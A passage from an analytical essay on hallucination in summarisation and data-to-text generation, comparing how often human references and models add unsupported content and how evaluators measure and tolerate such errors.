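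On this test the rates differ widely, in the order that the survey's claim about tolerance would predict, with chat the least faithful. But annotators had already edited the ToTTo sentences to fit their tables, so that figure can't show what writers do when left alone. QReCC is also conversational, yet the gap between it and Wizard of Wikipedia is 72 points, much wider than the gap between Wizard of Wikipedia and the news summaries. The writers' purpose seems to matter more than whether they were writing in a conversation.

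Even the ranking should be treated with caution. Hasan and colleagues found unsupported information in 24.6 per cent of CNN/DM summaries, whereas Rashkin and colleagues' result implies 45.9 per cent. One of Rashkin and colleagues' examples is a summary which says that Blackpool are bottom of the Championship, a division of English football, when the article does not mention the league table. The journalist may have assumed that sports readers knew this. Rashkin and colleagues warn that audits cannot be compared directly because their annotators, instructions and units differ.

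The claim that people depart from the source at similar rates is therefore too strong. A weaker claim is better supported, which is that most of the human texts in XSum and WikiBio contain something their sources do not support. These datasets belong to summarisation and data-to-text, the two supposedly strict tasks, so researchers can't have become strict about them by observing that human writers rarely add anything.

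### Repairing the references

Some researchers responded by changing the human texts. To build ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues first collected Wikipedia sentences that seemed to match a table, for instance because both contained the same number with at least three digits. Annotators then highlighted the cells that supported each sentence and set the sentence aside if there were none, as in about 30 per cent of cases. They deleted unsupported phrases and then replaced any unclear "she" or "he" with a name, and a second group corrected the grammar.

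The deletions changed 85.3 per cent of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 words and punctuation marks to 15.9. This is further evidence of how much writers add, although some of the original sentences were only loosely related to their tables.

The cuts could remove the point of a sentence. One original sentence reported that a runner named Webb had failed to qualify for the Beijing Olympics in the 1500 metres after finishing fifth in the US trials. The final version keeps the date, place, time and fifth-place finish but drops the failure to qualify, which a sports editor would probably have kept over almost anything else. The shorter sentence is still a better description of the table, because a program could learn to write it without guessing.

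Wang repaired RotoWire with a program that identified which player or team each sentence was about and compared the numbers in it with the box score. The program kept a run of sentences about the same player or team if at least one number matched, and removed the rest. This cut the average report from 14.0 sentences to 8.6. Because one matching number was enough to keep a whole run, some unsupported remarks may remain. The resulting dataset, RotoWire-FG (for "fact grounding"), also includes about 50 per cent more games.

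Instead of trimming the reference reports, Wang could have enlarged the source. A fixture list would support many of the statements about upcoming games, and a database of past results would support some of those about form. RotoWire-FG does add some team statistics, such as the points scored in each half, but Wang left fully restoring the missing information to future work. Either approach would remove hallucinations from the references, but trimming produces plainer reports, while a larger source would let programs write more like the journalists.

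Researchers have been less consistent with summaries. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a 2021 version of XSum left out the examples that an automatic classifier labelled unfaithful. But XSum remains in use, and *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a dataset of Hindi summaries.

Ji and colleagues say that references diverge from their sources either because researchers paired the two by rough rules or because the task inevitably involves divergence. WikiBio was paired by rough rules, so on this view its additions are defects in the data. There is a reason to treat open-domain chat differently, since a reply has to add something to the conversation.

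This is convincing for WikiBio, where a computer matched sentences to infoboxes that the writers may never have looked at. It is less convincing for RotoWire, because mentioning a winning streak is as natural in a match report as giving an opinion is in a chat, and a report without such context would be duller. The divergence in the dialogue datasets can also be repaired. FaithDial's annotators rewrote replies from Wizard of Wikipedia to fit their snippets, much as ToTTo's annotators had rewritten sentences to fit their tables. Whether an addition counts as a defect depends on whether researchers want a program to describe a box score or to report on a game, and they cannot settle that by counting what journalists add.

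## Errors counted in machine-written summaries

Programs trained on XSum learned to add information, as the journalists who wrote its summaries did, but without the same accuracy. One summarised the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination by reporting that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. The first name, the party and the result are all wrong.

That program was one of four that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020, all on the same 500 BBC articles. Three were trained only on XSum. The fourth, BERTS2S, was first trained on a large body of general text, as current language models are. Maynez and colleagues used the same test as for the journalists' summaries, which requires all three annotators to mark the same word as unsupported. Depending on the program, between 73.1 and 79.3 per cent of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 76.9 per cent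 of the journalists' summaries. But the programs misused material from the article more often, in 17 to 20 per cent of summaries, compared with 7.4 per cent for the journalists.

The larger difference was in whether the additions were true. Annotators checked the hallucinated machine summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google, and Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. If under one addition in ten is true, the rule for unsupported statements requires a true addition to help the reader more than nine times as much as a false one harms them. Few readers of a news summary would benefit that much from a detail such as the year of an election.

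The 90 per cent figure, however, comes from judgements of whole summaries, not of single additions. A summary passed only if all three annotators found support for everything in it. A fifth program, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the audit because its automatic scores were low, wrote of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" and the 2016 election. The year is right, but there was no such MP, so the whole summary would fail. Individual additions were therefore probably true more often than the 90 per cent figure suggests.

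Summarisation researchers had a strict norm of faithfulness, but at the time they usually scored systems with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.16 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect). The human-written summaries were full of details missing from the source documents, so a program could even raise its score by guessing at similar ones.

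### The dispute over true additions

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, agreed with Maynez and colleagues that true additions are acceptable when they improve a summary, and tried to make that position workable. In their example, an article on asylum seekers mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary generated by a program called BART expands this to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A reader who doesn't follow European politics needs the title to make sense of the story.

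Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 summaries that BART had written of XSum articles, and labelled each one by hand. The articles supported 1,921 of them, and 55 misused something in the article. The other 862 were additions, of which 441 (51 per cent) were true and 421 were false or could not be confirmed. At that rate, the additions do more good than harm overall if the benefit of a true one is more than about 0.95 times the harm of a false or unconfirmed one.

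Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. If a summary contains two independent additions, each with a 51 per cent chance of being true, both will be true only about 26 per cent of the time. But BART's summaries averaged about one addition, so this can't explain the whole gap. BART was also one of the best programs of its day, and a name or a date may be easier to get right than a whole clause.

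Cao and colleagues then built a classifier to tell the true additions from the false. It compares two probabilities for each name or date, one from a language model given only the rest of the summary and one from a model also given the article. An article that mentions "Mr Juncker" should make "Jean-Claude" much more likely, but should do little for a wrong first name. An item is therefore more likely to be an error if the article hardly changes its probability. The classifier judged truth correctly for 91 per cent of the items in a test set, but about 85 per cent of the labelled items were true, so approving everything would have scored about 85. Still, when Cao and colleagues used the classifier to penalise false items during training, the summaries became more accurate without copying more from the articles.

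Readers have no such classifier. In the Juncker summary, the title appears in the same sentence and tone as the facts from the article, and a false title would look the same. Someone who knows that half of a program's additions are false has reason to doubt every unfamiliar name in its summaries, including names that came from the source. Even a true addition can therefore be a drawback for a reader who would have welcomed it.

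Readers also can't tell who is making an added claim. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. In one conversation, the assistant says it is looking up a recipe. A summary stating that the assistant "began looking up a recipe" reports that claim as fact, although nothing in the conversation establishes that it happened. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8 per cent of 192 summaries by the model Llama 3.3. They also count it as an error if a summary uses outside knowledge to correct a speaker. The correction would help a reader who wants to learn about the subject, but it would mislead a bank manager checking what an employee told a customer.

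Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem when, for instance, a bank's agent is talking to a client. Marking additions as background would show readers whose claims they are, but not whether they are true.

### Clinical notes

Strictness is harder to justify for medical notes, because a good note has to go beyond what anyone said aloud. Many doctors record a consultation as a SOAP note, which sets out the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the next steps (plan). Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that literal support is the wrong test for such notes.

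Vachhani and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes burning stomach pain after meals and at night, has taken ibuprofen every day for six months, and has a father with a history of stomach trouble. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining, and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a disease. The machine-written note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux as the assessment. Vachhani and colleagues regard these as the inferences a trained clinician would draw.

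Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write clinical notes from 100 anonymised transcripts covering several specialties, then had a language model judge the notes under two sets of instructions. Under the first, the judge had to flag every claim that nobody had explicitly stated in the conversation. Under the second, it was given entries from medical reference sources and could accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, but it still had to flag any drug, dose, procedure or test with no basis in the conversation. The average hallucination rate was 35.2 per cent under the first set and 9.1 per cent under the second. Human annotators put it at 10.4 per cent. The researchers warn that developers who train models against the first kind of judge will get notes that are literal and clinically incomplete.

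A strict evaluator could accept part of this without loosening their standards much. The first judge flagged "emesis" where the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Maynez and colleagues' definition counts paraphrases as supported, so a judge that flags them is stricter than the usual standard for summaries. Only the diagnoses are in dispute, but Vachhani and colleagues don't report how much of the fall from 35.2 to 9.1 per cent came from diagnoses and how much from paraphrases.

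The strict evaluator would object that a note records one doctor's judgement. The doctor in the example told the patient that tests were needed, but a colleague who later reads "peptic ulcer disease" will take it as that doctor's conclusion. The note's plan also mentions considering a specialist referral if symptoms persist. The lenient judge accepted this because clinical guidelines recommend it, but the doctor had not suggested it.

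The sample note also contains details that medical reasoning could not supply. It gives the patient's age as 54, which is not in the transcript. It also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. One pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient mentioned smoking for about fifteen years but not how much. The lenient judge accepted "in no acute distress" as standard wording for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript doesn't give any vital signs. To show that the lenient judge still catches fabrications, Vachhani and colleagues use two blatant examples, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which appears in the sample note.

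The close match between 9.1 and 10.4 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two judges can flag the same proportion of claims while disagreeing about which ones. Vachhani and colleagues argue well against literal matching, but less convincingly for leaving inferences unmarked. Writing "Possible peptic ulcer disease, not yet confirmed" would keep the useful inference and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, who can correct the note before anyone else relies on it.

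### How current models do

More recent studies use much stronger models, but they differ in what they count. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, asked 14 models to summarise 1,278 news articles, split each summary into separate facts and had GPT-3.5 check whether the article supported each one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese fiction, research papers, news, recorded talks and European Union law. They averaged the results of four automatic checking methods, all running on GPT-5.4.

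FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues' test of long answers, also includes summarisation tasks. Its first version had 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). Its language-model judges first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. Each judge then gives the whole answer a single yes-or-no verdict (*Thomson*, 2026). In one task, a model must report a particular court's conclusion using only a legal document about medical marijuana, and every legal statement in its answer must trace back to that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* includes results for 15 models, scored by a newer set of judges.

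| Study | Models | Judge | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichander and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Facts that the article does not support | 3% |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues | Five models from 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Claims that the source does not support | 20–28% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best of 15) | Language models | Answers that fail | 26% |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | o4 mini (worst of 15) | Language models | Answers that fail | 71% |
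| Ramnath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Human annotators | Summaries with at least one hallucination | 70% |

The first and third rows look very different but may describe similar behaviour. If each fact in an answer has a 3 per cent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, an answer with ten facts has a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported fact. The rate from Ramnath and colleagues is high partly because of this effect and partly because their broad definition of hallucination includes reporting two turns of a conversation in the wrong order.

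Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues' newer study found far more unsupported claims than Ravichander and colleagues did. Both measured individual claims, so the unit of counting can't explain the difference. The newer study used harder material, and length seems to matter. When language-model judges rated the faithfulness of research-paper summaries on a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.26 points higher than the models' for the shortest third of papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest third. The checking methods may also be too strict, because they found between 15 and 31 per cent of the claims in the human summaries unsupported too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models have got worse.

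The judges also make errors. Ravichander and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's verdicts on 100 facts by hand and disagreed with nine, so the difference between GPT-4's 3 per cent and the 2 per cent they report for Llama 3 70B means little. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects scores reported by developers, lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 per cent. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2 per cent under the newer judges. The two versions of the model may differ, but a gap of nearly 14 points suggests that the choice of judge affects scores considerably.

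Newer models are sometimes worse than older ones at keeping to a document. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 per cent for grounding, five points below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0 per cent against 69.6 per cent for GPT-5. Between the same two Gemini versions, the score for answering difficult factual questions from memory rose from 63.2 to 76.4 per cent, so knowing facts and keeping to a source are evidently separate skills. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17 per cent, which means that roughly a quarter of even the leading model's answers failed. Developers have since released stronger models.

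The kind of error also seems to have changed. In 2020, additions from outside the article were far more common than misuse of its contents. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the better models in their study and found that 83 misrepresented the article and only 17 introduced outside information. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those 17. Some of the change is due to the task, because these models were instructed to summarise and had not been trained to imitate XSum's journalists.

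In a small test of more recent models, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues asked five models to write an abstract of the team's own unpublished paper and found eight errors. Six changed something the paper states. Claude, for example, wrote of eight linguistic measures where there were seven, and Gemini got the name of a checking method wrong. The other two were additions, including a numerical range that Qwen attached to one method without any basis in the paper. If most errors now misstate the source, the dispute over true additions concerns a minority of them, since nobody in that dispute defends a summary that gets the source's own numbers wrong.

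### How many additions are true now

The older argument for strictness depended on additions being mostly false, so judging whether it still holds requires a current figure for how many are true. None of these newer studies gives this figure directly. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues come closest, because they ran their checks twice, once with only the source as evidence and once with web pages as well.

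When only the source counted as evidence, human summaries scored about six percentage points higher than the models' summaries on four of the five datasets. The exception was SciNews, which pairs research papers with articles for the general public. There the source supported 68.9 per cent of the claims in human summaries and about 74 per cent of those in the models' summaries. When web evidence also counted, the human score rose to about the same level as on the other datasets. The science writers had evidently added explanations that were true but not in the paper.

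The same two runs could yield an estimate of how often unsupported claims are true. Let s be the share of claims that the source supports, and t the share that either the source or the web supports. The share of unsupported claims that outside evidence backs up is then

**(t − s)/(1 − s).**

For the human science summaries, s is 0.689. If t were 0.85, a value invented for illustration, the share would be 0.161/0.311, or about 52 per cent. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues do not report this share for people or models, but they conclude that people more often add material as deliberate context and models more often fabricate it. The scores fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that models misread the source more often. A claim that misreads the source counts as unsupported in both runs, so such models would score below the human writers even if everything they added were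 true.

The accuracy of additions probably varies a lot between models. On the leaderboard's questions from memory, the weakest model scored 16 per cent and the strongest 76 per cent. Those questions are deliberately hard, and the additions in a summary are likely to be more familiar facts, such as a politician's first name. If nine in ten of a model's additions were true, the benefit of a true one would need to be only a ninth of the harm of a false one for the two to balance, the reverse of the ratio in 2020. Attribution would then be almost the only reason for strictness in ordinary news summaries, and that reason does not weaken as models learn more.

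### Frequency and acceptability

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Writing "eight measures" instead of seven in an abstract adds as much to the count as inventing a drug allergy in a medical note. Ravichander and colleagues graded errors in simplified texts by how much each one changed the meaning. About 94 per cent of the insertions introduced a new idea and so counted as severe. But these grades measure the change to the text, and a large change can be harmless if nobody acts on it.

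Error rates also don't measure how much error researchers will accept. Ravichander and colleagues found that 3 per cent of the facts in GPT-4's summaries were unsupported, compared with 13 per cent in biographies it wrote from memory. The two tests used different checking methods, but one would expect such a gap because only the summarisation task supplies the facts. The gap isn't evidence that anyone tolerates more errors in biographies.

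In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to record whether each hallucination was acceptable. Annotators could label a hallucination "benign" if it was clearly absent from the source but supported by general knowledge or reasoning, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. They could also choose "questionable", if people might differ, or "unwanted". The 660 summaries, written by ten models, were chosen because automatic detectors had disagreed about many of them, so the hallucination rates are much higher than for typical summaries.

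The results depended heavily on which hallucinations were tolerated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced unwanted hallucinations in 49.2 per cent of its summaries, which placed it fourth of the ten. When benign and questionable cases also counted, its rate rose to 83.6 per cent and it fell to joint seventh. In 21.3 per cent of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A developer might reasonably use the first ranking to choose a summariser for a news app and the second to choose one for contracts.

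These labels are still only specialists' guesses about readers. The 11 annotators were graduate students and machine-learning engineers, and most were experts in detecting hallucinations. Their agreement was 0.75 out of 1 for the clear cases, but it dropped to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. When they worked alone in the first round, agreement was sometimes no better than chance, and it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues attribute this to errors that even experienced annotators overlook. The annotators had the passage and a tool that highlighted the sentences most similar to each claim, so an ordinary reader with only the summary would presumably overlook more.

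## Errors counted in texts generated from data

A text is usually easier to check against a table or database record than against an article, because each fact in a table has its own labelled field. Evaluators can measure faithfulness partly by counting fields and matching words.

### Two measures of faithfulness

For short texts, researchers often use the slot error rate. A slot is a field that the text is supposed to express, such as a hotel's name. If the input has N slots and the text omits p of them and adds q that were not there, the rate is

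**(p + q)/N.**

In the example from Ji and colleagues, the record for the Pickwick Hotel has two slots, its name and its moderate price range (N = 2). A sentence that gives both but adds "in san diego" omits no slots (p = 0) and adds one (q = 1), so its slot error rate is 1/2. A sentence that named the hotel but left out the price would also score 1/2. The measure counts omissions and additions equally, and it does not depend on whether the hotel really is in San Diego.

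The formula has no separate term for wrong values. If a program wrongly puts the hotel in a "high" price range, an evaluator could count one slot as missing and one as added, which gives a rate of 1. An evaluator who checked only whether the sentence mentioned a price would get 0. The formula also doesn't count text that fits no slot, such as "I hope you enjoy your stay".

Researchers have usually scored longer descriptions with BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts the words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. BLEU penalises a faithful program when the reference contains facts that the table lacks. Dhingra and colleagues designed a measure called PARENT to check the output against both the table and the reference.

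PARENT scores every run of one to four words in the output. A run gets full credit if it appears in the reference. Otherwise it gets credit according to how likely the table is to support it, which the simplest version estimates as the share of the run's words that appear in the table. PARENT also measures how much of the table and the reference the output covers, giving little weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. It then combines accuracy and coverage into a single score.

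Dhingra and colleagues illustrate the difference between BLEU and PARENT with the drummer Michael Dahlquist, whose infobox gives his birthplace, Seattle, but not his band. One hypothetical output calls him a drummer in the Grateful Dead, and another a drummer from Seattle, Washington. BLEU scores the sentence with the false band higher, by 0.79 to 0.73, because its wording is closer to the reference. PARENT gives no credit for "Grateful Dead", half credit for "from Seattle" and full credit for "Seattle, Washington", and it scores the true sentence higher, by 0.84 to 0.76.

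Word matching can't detect a fact assigned to the wrong field. Dahlquist was born in Seattle and died in Skokie, Illinois, but "born in Skokie" would get as much credit for accuracy as "born in Seattle" because both place names are in the data.

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose the better of two sentences about a table. Workers had to count any information that was not in the table against a sentence, even if it was true and valuable. On the resulting scale, the best type of program scored 0.40 and the sentences from Wikipedia scored 0.20. Workers also considered how natural and informative each sentence was, but penalising true additions probably helped the program score higher than the human writers.

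### Conversations about a database

In the hotel example, the program is answering a customer in conversation, but evaluators still apply the slot error rate, which Ji and colleagues also list among the measures for data-to-text. They give a similar example from Hong Kong, in which the recommendation in the program's record is the Peninsula Hotel in the district of Tsim Sha Tsui. A faulty program might instead recommend the Raffles Hotel in the Central district. The Raffles Hotel they mean is in Singapore, so a customer who looked for it in Hong Kong would not find it.

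Tolerance for hallucination therefore seems to be low wherever text is generated from a database, including in dialogue. An evaluator with the Pickwick Hotel's record would find the same error in a sentence about the hotel whether it appeared in a chat or on a listings page. The survey's contrast between strict data-to-text and lenient dialogue works only if "dialogue" mostly means open-domain chat. A booking program can greet the customer or express sympathy without affecting its slot error rate, but it has no more freedom over prices and addresses than a program writing a brochure.

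### Programs trained on tables

If programs learn to hallucinate from references full of unsupported facts, cleaner references should help. ToTTo let researchers test how much, because its annotators had deleted whatever the table didn't support. Parikh and colleagues trained several programs on about 120,000 of these edited sentences and had people judge 500 outputs from each of the best two. An output passed only if the table or one of the human-written references supported everything in it. The two programs passed 76.2 and 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for the references.

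About a quarter of the outputs failed even though the training sentences were clean and averaged only 17 words. One program reported that Western Province had won a 1939 rugby match 17–6, when it had lost by that score. Another output said a motorcycle season had eight races instead of six, a number the program could have got right only by counting table entries. Clean references may well reduce hallucination, but they don't ensure that a program reads a table correctly.

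Both programs were based on BERT, an early language model. One was first trained on books alone, and the other on books and Wikipedia, including the original, unedited sentences. On tables unlike those in the training set, the program trained on Wikipedia scored lower for faithfulness, at 66.6 per cent against 74.2. It may have reproduced facts that the annotators had deleted, although Parikh and colleagues did not test this.

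Thomson and Reiter examined longer texts. They collected 21 basketball reports averaging 289 words, seven generated by each of three programs. Three crowd workers who regularly played or watched basketball marked every error in each report. The researchers kept the errors that a majority agreed on, along with some whose type was disputed. This left 418 errors, about 20 per report. The examples below come from a report that Thomson and Reiter assembled to illustrate the method.

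| Type of error | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | The Memphis Grizzlies scored 59 points in the first half (they scored 46) |
| Name, including days of the week | 105 | The game took place on Monday (it was Wednesday) |
| Other word | 80 | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Phoenix Suns in the first half (they were behind) |
| Misleading context | 19 | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points to the Grizzlies' total (he played for the Suns) |
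| Not checkable | 6 | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season |
| Other | 3 | |
| No agreement on the type | 21 | |

Wrong numbers and names made up 69 per cent of the errors. Very few errors were uncheckable, partly because the workers could look things up outside the box score. An evaluator limited to the programs' own data would have classed some of the other errors as uncheckable, along with some true statements that the workers had accepted.

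Researchers who built such programs had often relied on an automatic check that extracts facts from a report and looks for them in the data. Like ROUGE in summarisation, this check was a poor guide to accuracy. Programs had scored above 90 per cent on it, but Thomson and Reiter found that it caught only 34 per cent of the number errors and 39 per cent of the name errors, and could not detect the other types.

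### Language models

In 2024, general-purpose language models still made errors in most of the texts they wrote from data. For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) downloaded fresh data for five tasks, so the models could not have seen the test before. The tasks were to write weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice-hockey reports, health chart captions and short descriptions of people and things from the database Wikidata. They instructed each model not to add any information.

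Human annotators found at least one error in 76 to 86 per cent of the texts generated by three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, and in 61 per cent of those generated by GPT-3.5. Statements that contradicted the data were the most common error overall. On Wikidata, where the inputs were short and simple, uncheckable statements were more common, at 1.01 per text compared with 0.11 contradictions. In the paper's made-up example about a Nokia phone, the text says the phone is produced in Finland, which the data doesn't mention, and gives the wrong screen size.

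Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the test with newer models. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge and found that it ranked systems much as human annotators did. They also further trained one model, Qwen3-32B, on about 40,000 sets of facts paired with human-written descriptions, none from the five test tasks. The table shows the average number of errors per text. Input length is in tokens (words or parts of words).

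| Task | Average input length | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata descriptions | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Ice-hockey reports | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Phone descriptions | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Weather forecasts | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 | 1.86 |
| Health chart captions | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per text across the five tasks, so at least 43 per cent of its texts had none. In the 2024 study, which used an earlier GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.42 errors per text and only 24 per cent of its texts had none. The judges differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is probably large. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

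Extra training on faithful descriptions reduced Qwen3-32B's errors in four of the five tasks. Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on texts that the larger one had written. The smaller model's uncheckable statements fell from 0.53 to 0.05 per text, but it still contradicted the data 1.13 times per text. A model can apparently learn to stop adding facts without learning to report the data accurately.

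In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to write 20 statements about each of 100 invented tables, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". A language model then wrote a short program to check each statement against the table. Between 99.5 and 100 per cent of the statements referred only to things in the table, but only 48.7 per cent of those by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were true. For each of the two GPT-OSS models, more than 90 per cent were true.

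By the first of these counts, Llama 3.1 8B's output needed almost no correction, although more than half of its statements were false. The model may have added so little outside information because the tables were invented, and it had no facts to draw on about patients who don't exist. Its errors came from filtering and counting rows, which the task required.

### Claims that the records cannot confirm

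Statements with "most" are a simple kind of derived claim, meaning one that combines several entries instead of repeating a single one. Let R be the group that a statement is about and S the set of things with the stated property. Eida and colleagues count "most R are S" as true when

**|R ∩ S| > ½|R|,**

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. Five rows from one of their tables include three patients who don't smoke, aged 46, 68 and 76. Two of the three are over 60, so "most of the non-smokers in the table are over 60" is true.

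A program might write "most of the clinic's non-smokers are over 60". This may also be true, but a reader can't confirm it from five rows unless the clinic has only five patients. Checking a derived claim like this requires a source that contains every record the claim covers, while checking a single fact, such as one patient's age, requires only the entry for that fact.

Basketball reports often break this condition. Thomson and Reiter quote one in which a program wrote that the Miami player Hassan Whiteside had scored 37 points in the last two games, when he had scored 33. The program had no data on the earlier game. If the box score showed that he had scored 20 points in the second game, for example, it would rule out any two-game total below 20, but both 33 and 37 would remain possible. Even if the program had written 33, the box score could not have confirmed it.

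Other claims look similar but can be checked from the data with arithmetic, so errors in them are errors of calculation. The programs could have added the points for the first two quarters in the box score to get the half-time score, but they often invented one instead. They also almost always misused "double-double", which means reaching double figures in two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds.

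A true sentence may count as a hallucination if the people who prepared a test's input left out the records that support it. Most programs trained on ToTTo saw only the highlighted cells of each table and their headings. One human-written reference says that the American football player Travis Kelce set "personal career highs" in his last college season. A program described that season's figures correctly but left out the career highs, which it could have worked out only by comparing seasons. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output* (2024) cites earlier work acknowledging that ToTTo's annotators had not always highlighted the cells a description needs.

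Evaluators find uncheckable claims hard to classify. The three human annotators in the study by Song and colleagues agreed well about which statements contradicted the data (0.81, where 1 is perfect), but much less about which were uncheckable. A strict rule against unsupported claims is therefore harder to apply consistently than a rule against contradictions.

### Where strictness comes from

Ji and colleagues say that tolerance is very low when data-to-text is used in the real world, for example to describe patient records or analyse experimental results. Readers of these texts may act on a figure without seeing the table, and a false number is hard to notice because 59 points looks as plausible as 46. In science, claims derived from the data add a further risk. If a results table lists average scores of 81 and 80 for two methods but doesn't show how much the scores vary, a program can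 correctly report that the first average is higher, but the table doesn't support calling the difference statistically significant, even if it is.

Tolerance for errors varies widely within data-to-text. Thomson and Reiter estimated that published sports stories would need to average fewer than one error each, and preferably no more than one in every ten stories. For medical reports that help doctors make decisions, they put the limit at one error in every thousand reports. These figures are two specialists' guesses about what editors and doctors would accept, not measurements. They make the medical limit a hundred times stricter than even the preferred limit for sports.

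They set a looser limit for sport because sports stories are mainly entertainment. On the ice-hockey task, Qwen3-32B with extra training averaged 0.02 errors per report, which is below the preferred limit for sport, although those reports were probably simpler than a full basketball story. Such a test cannot show whether a system meets the medical limit, because each task had only 100 texts and a single error would put the average at 0.01, ten times the limit.

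### Colour in a sports report

The case for leniency in sports reports is that good ones add colour and context, as RotoWire's journalists did about five times per report. Removing such material from the training data, as Wang did, brings the generated text closer to the data, but Thomson and Reiter note that it also limits the kinds of sentence a program can write.

This argument supports adding true colour, but not letting a program guess. Suppose a program adds five statements to a report, each true with probability p, and makes no other errors. It will make 5(1 − p) errors on average. To stay within 0.1 errors per report, p must be at least 0.98. If p were 0.78, as in the example of Houston's previous game, the program would average 1.1 errors per report, which exceeds even the limit of one. Readers who want entertainment may tolerate an occasional error, but not a program that routinely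 makes up the colour.

The obvious remedy is to give the program more data. Past results and a fixture list might support up to 65 per cent of the statements that Wang found unsupported, and a play-by-play record could support most of the statements about events during the game. Thomson and Reiter mention one team that had already given its program data from other games. With those records in the source, "won two straight" is either faithful or wrong rather than an extrinsic hallucination, and even a strict evaluator would accept it if it were right.

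A larger source also gives a program more to misread. The tables used by Parikh and colleagues had a median of 87 cells, of which annotators had highlighted three. When the researchers gave a BERT-based program the whole table instead of the highlighted cells, its PARENT score fell from 52.6 to 30.7 out of 100. Current models handle long inputs far better, but GPT-4.1 still made the fewest errors on the Wikidata task, which had the shortest inputs. The tasks differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

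Developers can reduce this risk by doing the calculations first. Ji and colleagues describe a system that adds pre-calculated results to the table, so the program only has to put them into words. For basketball, an ordinary database query could calculate the streak and add it as another field. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) recommends something similar for models that query business databases. These models often make errors because they have to infer what the data means, and developers can avoid this by including definitions in the input. The input to a basketball program could likewise define a double-double.

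More data would settle most of the conflict over sports reports, but some colourful statements are judgements, such as the claim that one player carried the team, and others describe players' thoughts or worries, which aren't in any table of results. A fan will read "carried the team" as the writer's opinion and can disagree with it. In a report written from a patient's chart, "coping well with the treatment" would read as a clinical finding, so a program should write it only if someone who examined the patient has recorded it.

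## Experiments on whether faithfulness makes conversation less engaging

A match report without judgements or colour is duller but still useful. Ji and colleagues' case for leniency in chat depends on two assumptions: that the same dullness would spoil a conversation, and that engagement competes with faithfulness. For the case to hold under the rule for unsupported statements, the penalty for a dull reply, d, must be substantial, and the program must be able to avoid it only by saying things that its source does not support.

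Since 2018, researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly by making programs more faithful and asking people to rate the replies. Most of these tests use conversations in which one speaker has a passage to draw on, because faithfulness is hard to measure without a source.

### Programs that copy the source

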